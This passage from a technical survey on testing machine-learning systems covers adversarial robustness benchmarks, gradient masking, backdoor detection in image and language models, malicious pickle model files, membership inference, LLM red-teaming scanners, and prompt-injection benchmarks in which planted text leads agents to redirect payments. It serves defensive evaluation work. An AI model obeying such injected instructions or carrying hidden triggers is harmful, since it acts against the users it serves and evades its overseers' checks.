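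AutoAttack doesn't require the user to choose settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and counts an image as robust only if none of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and one uses only the network's outputs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example with 50 images in *RobustBench*. The network classified 46 correctly without an attack, 29 under ordinary PGD, and 26 after two of AutoAttack's four attacks were run.

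RobustBench is a leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists its leaders and compares them with the best ordinary classifiers:

| Data and permitted change | Under attack | Unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
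| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use the same method, MeanSparse, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Before then, scores on the first row's test rose from 44.04% for a PGD-trained network from 2018 to 65.87% for the leader in late 2020, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

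Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on the second row's test to 17.5 points on the third's. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the same one.

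### Search and proof bracket the truth

An attack may miss a counterexample, so accuracy under attack can only overstate a network's robustness. A verifier may fail to prove a true property, so certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof of robustness, can only understate it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If the first number ever exceeds the last on the same images, one of the tools has a bug.

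*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both attack and verification results for a CIFAR-10 network, with input changes of up to 8/255. The network classified 36.69% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.84%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so only about 85 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt.

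This network, the student, learned partly from a "teacher" of the same architecture that had received only adversarial training. The teacher scored 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but the tests show only that its robustness lies between almost zero and 42%. It is also far more accurate on unaltered images, at 73.55% against 53.69%. An engineer who needs a guaranteed minimum level of robustness would still choose the student.

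### Defences that only defeat the search

The upper limit is useful only if the attack is strong, and an attack can fail even when the network is not robust. Suppose we multiply all the scores of the two-pixel network by 1,000. The highest score stays the highest, so every input keeps its label. But the margin at the start is now 400, and the probability of the wrong label, about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, is too small for the computer to store. The loss and its gradient become exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The counterexample at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 still exists, and an attacker who divides the scores by 1,000 finds it in three steps.

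Many published defences turned out to work this way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the record. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients, and defeated all seven. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more from 2018 to 2020. Each time, the researchers used adaptive attacks, which they designed for a particular defence after studying how it worked.

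A recent case shows what such an attack involves. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" copies an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and lets several inner layers of the network each predict a label. An operation called CrossMax then combines the predictions by rescaling the layers' scores and taking, for each label, the third-highest. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset, with changes of up to 8/255:

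| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while computing the attack. The altered images also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had mostly been preventing the search from finding existing counterexamples.

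Testing the attack itself would have given a warning. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the network so that every image was certain to have a counterexample nearby. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates other checks on attacks. One compares gradient-based attacks with attacks that see only the network's outputs. Gradient-based attacks have more information, so if they do much worse, the gradient is probably misleading.

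Attacks can also contain bugs. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' study reported that their attack removed almost all of the defence's robustness. Fort, who had co-designed the defence, found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that each round of the attack measured its change from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change therefore reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table shows their new results. They now save the altered images and measure them with a separate program, which would have caught the error.

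Fort also questions the specification. Two attacks within the permitted limit changed the network's answer from house to "road" for one image and from sea to "mountain" for another. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of labels mostly agreed with the new answers. If people change their answer as well, it is doubtful that the network made an error. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, but they show that even a small ε does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

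Researchers concluded from this history that anyone who proposes a defence should attack it with methods adapted to it, assuming that the attacker knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attack, so the defence's designers could have tried the same steps. The RobustBench leaderboard addresses the same problem by accepting only defences that standard attacks can test fairly. A defence must have gradients that are generally non-zero, use no randomness and run no optimisation of its own while classifying. The leaderboard's maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks and aim to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

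*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks also get past defences for language models. AI agents may soon save experts time in designing such attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research. These agents used models from 2025, and current models are much better at this work.

### Failures without an attacker

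Weather, worn cameras and new surroundings also change a model's inputs, and a model's robustness to attacks is a poor predictor of its accuracy under these changes. CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test images with added fog, blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy over all the corruptions, so a tester has to check each condition separately to avoid missing a result such as the one for fog, which would matter to someone building a car.

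A change in the source of the data can do as much damage. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a task of detecting tumour tissue in microscope images. A network trained on images from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new images from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of images from a hospital not included in its training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. This test needs no search, but someone has to collect and label data from the new source.

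### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing does not need labels. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. The earlier check that mirrored aircraft encounters produce mirrored advice is an example.

Zhou and Sun, in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019), applied the idea to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles with a lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points, and ignores points outside the area where the car can drive. Extra points out there should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear:

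if cloud′ = cloud + points outside the driving area, then obstacles(cloud′) ≥ obstacles(cloud)

Zhou and Sun took 1,000 recorded clouds and added random points outside the driving area, then compared the number of obstacles that Apollo reported before and after. They repeated this with three amounts of noise:

| Points added | Clouds in which Apollo reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
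| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A point cloud normally has more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1%. The test did not require anyone to label obstacles, but without labels it cannot show which of the two results was wrong, because Apollo may have detected an obstacle in the original cloud that did not exist. The test also compares only the number of obstacles, so it misses cases in which a false obstacle replaces a real one. The results apply to the 2018 Apollo software.

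The tester must also choose the relation carefully. It is reasonable to require that adding light fog not change the steering, but requiring that the speed also stay the same would penalise a car for slowing down when it should.

### Searching for dangerous scenarios

A crash usually results from a sequence of events, so a tester may have to search over whole situations in a simulator. Two tools from the University of California, Berkeley, can be used together for this. Scenic is a language for describing a family of scenes, such as "a pedestrian steps into the road 10 to 30 metres ahead of the car". VerifAI picks values from the permitted ranges, runs the simulator and scores the result against a specification in temporal logic.

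The score is a number, which lets the search make progress before it finds a failure. If the car must always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, the score for one run is

smallest distance during the run − 2

A run with a score of 0.3 was safe but close to failing, so VerifAI can try similar values next. A run with a negative score is a counterexample. Most driving simulators don't provide gradients, so the search uses random sampling or statistical methods that concentrate on the regions with the lowest scores.

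In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested whether failures found this way also happen on a real road. In their main scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited, while Apollo drove the simulated car. The researchers then repeated selected safe and unsafe cases on a California test track, with Apollo driving a real car and a dummy standing in for the pedestrian.

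Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% were also unsafe, while 93.3% of those based on safe simulations were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to try on the track, where each run takes much longer, but it could not replace track tests. The percentages are rough because there were few runs. For example, five unsafe runs out of eight would give 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 91%.

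Such a search covers only what the Scenic program describes. If the program doesn't include a child behind a parked van, VerifAI will never test that case, however long it runs.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run, since a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

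The comparison with code is weak, because a network's faults are rarely located in a single unit. For example, the three-unit network from the first section fails only in a narrow spike around x = 0.5. A single test at x = 0.9 turns all three units on and so gives 100% coverage, but the output there is correctly zero. Adding a test at x = 0.1 also covers the "off" state of every unit and still misses the fault. A stricter measure that required every combination of "on" and "off" would force a test into the spike, but a real network has far too many combinations to test.

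Experiments on real networks support the same conclusion. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) added a term to standard attacks that rewarded activating more units. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected failures, less natural images and a bias towards certain labels. Dong and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness across 100 networks and found only a limited correlation. Very low coverage may still indicate that a set of tests is too uniform, but high coverage is not evidence that a network has few faults. Testers would do better to put the effort into stronger attacks and a wider range of conditions.

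## Testing the security of AI systems

The attacks in the previous section changed only a model's input. An attacker may also corrupt the training data, tamper with the model file, query the running system to extract private information, or plant text where an agent will read it. A security test therefore starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Threat categories

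*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability stops the system from working, one on integrity makes it give wrong outputs, and one on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which a user gets round the restrictions on what the model will do. Attacks through suppliers have their own category. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers.

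The table arranges the main threats by what the attacker can reach.

| Within reach | Threats in the taxonomy | What a test reports | Protection by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | backdoor and targeted poisoning | a suspicion score, sometimes a likely trigger | none in general use |
| Model file | supply-chain attacks | risky instructions in the file | formats that hold only data |
| Running interface | membership inference, data extraction, direct prompt injection | share of records or attacks that succeed | differential privacy, for training data only |
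| Documents and tools | indirect prompt injection | attack success rate, tasks completed | rules on where data may flow |

The last column is short because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs, unlike some cryptography. Most protections are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Hidden triggers

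In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. A traffic-sign network might learn that a small yellow square always means "limit 80". It still reads ordinary signs correctly, so an accuracy test on those signs doesn't detect the backdoor. A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so most tools examine the model itself.

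IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on such tools. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has known clean and poisoned models for comparison.

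Trigger inversion starts from an output and searches for a trigger that produces it. In its simplest form, the tool looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to many different images, and repeats this for every label. If most labels need a large patch but "limit 80" needs only a few pixels, the tool reports that label and the patch it found. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

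A small patch that changes a network's output is not proof of sabotage, because the network may have learned a shortcut by accident. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, the network may classify anything on grass as a cow, and an attacker can also exploit that shortcut. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans, and report that nobody can yet remove a trigger and be certain that the model is clean.

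Language models are harder to check because a trigger can be any phrase, or even a topic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible at this scale. Newer scanners avoid trying every phrase. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, because it may repeat poisoned examples it memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed harmful outputs and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

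These results depend on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the franchise. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of the 18 models whose poisoning biased a whole task and had no trigger phrase. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the text that the scanner extracted from all 18, so a person reading that text might have noticed the poisoning.

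False alarms also depend on which clean models the developers used to set the detector's threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that flagged two clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms.

When few models are poisoned, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-ons for image generators, and flags 96.6% of the poisoned ones and 11% of the clean ones. If 10 add-ons in a collection of 1,000 are poisoned, it will flag about 10 poisoned and 109 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged add-ons is poisoned. It also ranks the likely trigger words, which a reviewer can then try, and the true one comes first in 89% of cases.

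### Model files that can run code

Loading a model file can run an attacker's program before the model has processed any input. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can import and call Python functions. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data, so loading a file in these formats can't run an attacker's code unless the loading software has an exploitable bug. The weights can still contain a hidden trigger in any format.

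Pickle is still common. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. One defence is a restricted loader, which permits only listed functions, but one such loader, PickleBall, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

Scanners read the file without loading it and report suspicious instructions. Qin and colleagues tested three of them, along with their own tool DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

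| Scanner | Files scanned | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could scan. ModelScan missed 7 malicious files and could not scan another 9, so it caught 76 of the 92.

The older scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports. This causes many false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as attackers. For example, a popular object detector uses a general Python function to look up one of its own components. DITTO records how the file would use each function and asks a language model whether that use is consistent with rebuilding a model. This takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for the others.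 Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves, so the results may overstate how well DITTO performs. An attacker could also try to mislead the language model by planting text in the file.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accuracy score can hide the files a scanner leaves undecided. The tests used artificial files grouped into 135 families, 70 known to be malicious and 65 known to be harmless. Every verdict the scanner ModelScan gave was correct, but it gave one for only 67 families and left 48 of the malicious ones undecided. A second scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious families but also 60 of the harmless ones. Rejecting a file when any of three scanners flagged it gave the same result as using ModelAudit alone.

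An engineer should treat a scanner's failure to return a verdict as a reason not to load a model file. In an experiment reported in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face labelled two malicious test files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format.

### Leaked training data

An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack membership inference. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

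To test whether a model reveals which records it was trained on, an auditor takes, say, 1,000 training records and 1,000 similar records that the developer left out of training. Models often have a lower loss on records they were trained on, so the simplest test labels a record a "member" of the training set whenever its loss falls below a threshold. The tool then reports what share of the members it identified and how many non-members it wrongly labelled as members.

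Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference test, which tries to identify the records a model was trained on. Suppose a test on 1,000 training records and 1,000 outside records correctly flags 10 training records and no outside ones. It is right about 1,010 of the 2,000 records, or 50.5%, which looks like guessing, yet it has exposed ten people's records as training data. Auditors therefore measure the share of training records identified at a very low false-alarm rate. The training and outside records must also be similar. If the outside records are newer, the test may only be telling old records from new ones.

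A low score shows only that this particular test failed. Differential privacy, by contrast, gives a proof that covers every possible test. The training algorithm limits the influence of each record and adds random noise, so that for any possible result

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result without the record)

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. Here ε measures the loss of privacy and is unrelated to the ε used for pixel changes in earlier sections. The share of members that a membership test identifies therefore cannot exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and 1% false alarms, the limit is 2.7%. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee sets no useful limit at that false-alarm rate. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a small constant to the limit. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

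Testing is still useful here because it can catch errors in the software. If a test identifies 20% of the members with a 1% false alarm rate, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. Sampling error aside, a developer who claimed ε = 1 has made a mistake.

### Scanners for language models

Other tools send a language model large numbers of hostile prompts and count how often they succeed. According to *garak* (2024), NVIDIA's garak has four kinds of component: generators connect to the model, probes supply the attacks, buffs vary the prompts, and detectors assess the responses. Most of its attacks are fixed prompts, and its report lists each prompt with the response and the assessment.

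Microsoft's PyRIT relies more on language models. One model converses with the target, while another decides after each response whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. This allows attacks that build up over several turns. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that PyRIT demands more of its users, who have to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine them.

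Both tools produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. In late 2024, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues compared four scanners' results with human judgements in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* and found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks.

Garak's detectors can still misjudge whether an attack succeeded. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and had a language model judge the same responses as garak's detectors. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories. In those categories, garak's detectors were right 72% of the time and the language model 89%. On prompts that invite the model to support false claims, garak's detector was right only 2% of the time. Most of its detectors look for particular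 words or patterns, so they can mistake a refusal for a successful attack. These accuracy figures rely on labels from a separate language model, which agreed with a person on 93% of 200 samples.

Replacing all the detectors in the 22 categories added about $5 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only 17 gave slightly better results, because simple pattern matching was more accurate in some categories.

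The measured success rate of an attack can depend on how success is defined. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as success and 1.3% if only a score of 5 did.

Known error rates make it possible to estimate the distortion. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones. If attacks on a model truly succeed 2% of the time, the expected score is

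0.02 × 0.764 + 0.98 × 0.023 ≈ 3.8%

A model with a true rate of 50% has an expected score of about 39%. The evaluator makes the safer model look less safe than it is and the weaker one look safer.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

A correctly measured success rate still means little without the attacker's budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

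1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 attempts, and more than 99% over 500. A defence that halves the success rate per attempt to 0.5% still leaves about a 39% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The 1% might mean that one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do. In that case, repeating a failed prompt is useless, but trying all 100 is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from their failures, as the history of image defences in the previous section shows. A useful test report therefore states how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker could see after each one, and what the attack cost. Query limits can protect a service that detects repeated attacks, but they do not help once the weights are public.

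### Prompt injection against agents

An agent that reads emails, web pages or hotel reviews cannot always distinguish information from instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in one of these texts, and an agent working for an innocent user may follow them.

AgentDojo, published in 2024, tests AI agents against prompt injection in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but a document the agent reads contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. Version 1.2.1 has 949 of these pairs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores success from the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment, so scoring does not require judging the agent's wording.

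*SecOPD* (2026) lists the three figures that AgentDojo reports. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack, and the attack success rate is the share of the attacker's tasks it completes. An agent can complete both tasks in the same run, so completing the user's task does not show that the attack failed.

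A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent did very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every reported attack under its default instructions, but the researchers found in the records that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. They then told it not to ask for clarification, which made the test of its resistance more meaningful.

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a defence can pass by recognising their wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, added an attacker that adapts. It can change one text that the agent will read and can see only whether its attacks succeed. It doesn't know the user's request or which defence is in place. A language model studies the earlier attempts and writes a new one, with a budget of six rounds per target. The results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, were:

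| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the agents' usefulness by between a quarter and a half when there was no attack, because they removed harmless text that the task required. DRIFT lowered the task completion rate by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

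The choice of model can affect test results more than the defence does. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence tested on that model would have looked excellent. A fair test also reports the attack's success rate without the defence.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves the agent to find out what to do. Ma and colleagues separated requests that state the whole action, such as changing an address to a given one, from open-ended requests such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17% of the fully stated requests and 54% of the open-ended ones. When the user has asked the agent to act on whatever a document contains, an attacker's entry can look like ordinary data, which leaves a filter for suspicious instructions with nothing to detect.

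### Rules on where data may flow

CaMeL and ROPE, two other defences in the same tests, track where each piece of data came from and check that origin before the agent acts, rather than trying to recognise attacks. For example, a rule might require that the recipient of a payment come from the user's own request. Text in an email then cannot set the recipient, however persuasive it is, because the check ignores its wording. This property can be proved from the system's design, whereas the resistance of a filter or a trained model can only be estimated by testing. The proof assumes that the rules are right and that the software enforces them correctly.

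The rules are hard to write. In one benchmark task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the recipient's name appears only in that file. A strict rule blocks the payment the user wants, while a rule that trusts the file lets anyone who can edit it choose the recipient. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points.

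Like the rules on tool calls described earlier, these rules do not check whether what the agent writes is true, so a summary may still repeat a false statement that an attacker planted in an email.

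## Checking transparency: explanations and how they are tested

An auditor who asks for transparency may want any of three things. The first is documentation of the system's purpose, training data and performance. The second is an explanation of a single decision, such as why the system gave the answer it did for a particular loan application or scan. The third is an analysis of the model's internal workings to find the computations that produce its behaviour.

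Tools can check documentation less thoroughly than explanations or internal analyses. A program can reject a model's description if the entry for training data is empty, or rerun a published accuracy test and compare the results, but it usually cannot detect a data source that the developer left out. ALTAI, a checklist from an EU expert group, includes transparency among its seven requirements but relies on developers to assess themselves, which Papademas and colleagues consider too subjective. The law requires some documentation, as a later section describes. Explanations and internal analyses describe the model itself, so a tool can check them against what the model does.

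### Dividing the credit among features

Attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to a single decision. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has an income (x₁) and also has savings (x₂) or a guarantor (x₃). Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and this applicant has all three, so the case is (1, 1, 1). Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary at random:

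v(nothing fixed) = 0.375

v(x₁) = 0.75

v(x₂) = v(x₃) = v(x₂, x₃) = 0.5

v(x₁, x₂) = v(x₁, x₃) = v(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S and i) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the average gain from fixing feature i, over all the orders in which one could fix the features one by one. For the applicant:

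φ₁ = ⅓ · 0.375 + ⅙ · 0.5 + ⅙ · 0.5 + ⅓ · 0.5 ≈ 0.458

φ₂ = ⅓ · 0.125 + ⅙ · 0.25 + ⅙ · 0 + ⅓ · 0 ≈ 0.083

The guarantor plays the same role as the savings, so its score is also 0.083. The three scores add up to 0.625, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.375.

Shapley values have four attractive properties. The scores add up to the difference from the average, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all four. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 30 features there are about a billion sets S, so SHAP usually estimates the values from samples.

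The formula does not specify how the other features should vary. For example, a model might approve whenever x₁ is 1 and ignore x₂, in a population where the two features are always equal. If the features vary independently, which is SHAP's default, a case of (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. If they vary as they do in the population, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so each gets 0.25. Varying them independently suits questions about what the model computes, while following the population is more useful for checking whether decisions follow a protected attribute such as ethnicity, even indirectly through another feature.

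Scores also depend on how the developer encodes a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that changing the age bands, for example, can change how age ranks among the features. A lender could choose bands that make age look unimportant to an auditor.

### Features that guarantee the answer

A formal explanation is a set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take:

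for every x′, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient. The applicant's approval has two such explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Income guarantees approval when combined with either savings or a guarantor.

The smallest sets of features whose change could reverse the decision are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, since the applicant would have to lose either the income or both of the others. These sets are closely related to adversarial examples, because they contain exactly the features an attacker would need to change. Every formal explanation must include at least one feature from each set, so {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are the only candidates here. A tool that has found all the sets of one kind can therefore calculate those of the other.

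### When the two methods disagree

In the loan example both methods make income the most important feature. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example where they contradict each other. The model has two features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output 1, and x₂ is irrelevant because it appears in no formal explanation. The average output is 0.75, which rises to 1 if x₁ is fixed and to 1.25 if x₂ is fixed. The Shapley values are

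φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½ · (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25

The calculation assigns zero to the feature that decides the output and all the credit to the irrelevant one. It is exact, so better sampling would not help. Létoffé and colleagues report that this can also happen with smooth functions.

Irrelevant features can also get larger absolute Shapley values than relevant ones in models built for practical use. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, checked two published decision trees for this problem. It occurred in 151 of the 768 possible cases for a medical tree, and in 82 of the 486 for a tree that predicts whether fruit is ripe.

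How much this matters depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that Shapley values and formal explanations measure different things. They reply that a score of zero for the decisive feature will mislead a decision-maker who sees it, whatever the score measures. They also quote early advocates of the method, who promised that a feature without influence would get zero.

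The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. In the two-feature model, x₂ does influence the output whenever x₁ is 0, and Shapley values average over those inputs too. In one of the medical cases, the patient's age and the absence of vomiting were enough to guarantee the prediction, so petechiae (small spots under the skin) were irrelevant. Yet their absence got a score of −0.143, about three times the size of the score for vomiting. In another case, the presence of petechiae alone guaranteed the same prediction. Their absence therefore makes that prediction less likely on average, which the negative score reflects, even though it could not change the result for the first patient.

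*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that explanations are statistics of a complicated function and, like other statistics, need a stated interpretation. A mean, for example, is useful to people who know it is a mean. By this standard, reports are at fault when they present Shapley values simply as "importance".

The critics have also proposed a fix in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), which keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the answer and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero. In the two-feature model, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The loan applicant's scores become 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167.

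Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these corrected scores. For complex models it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee may fail for other inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.84 on a dataset with four features to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for the smallest datasets. With hundreds of pixels, even two reasonable rankings may share few of their top five.

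### Computing a guarantee for a network

For a neural network, the guarantee is a question for a verifier. The simplest procedure starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. In the loan example:

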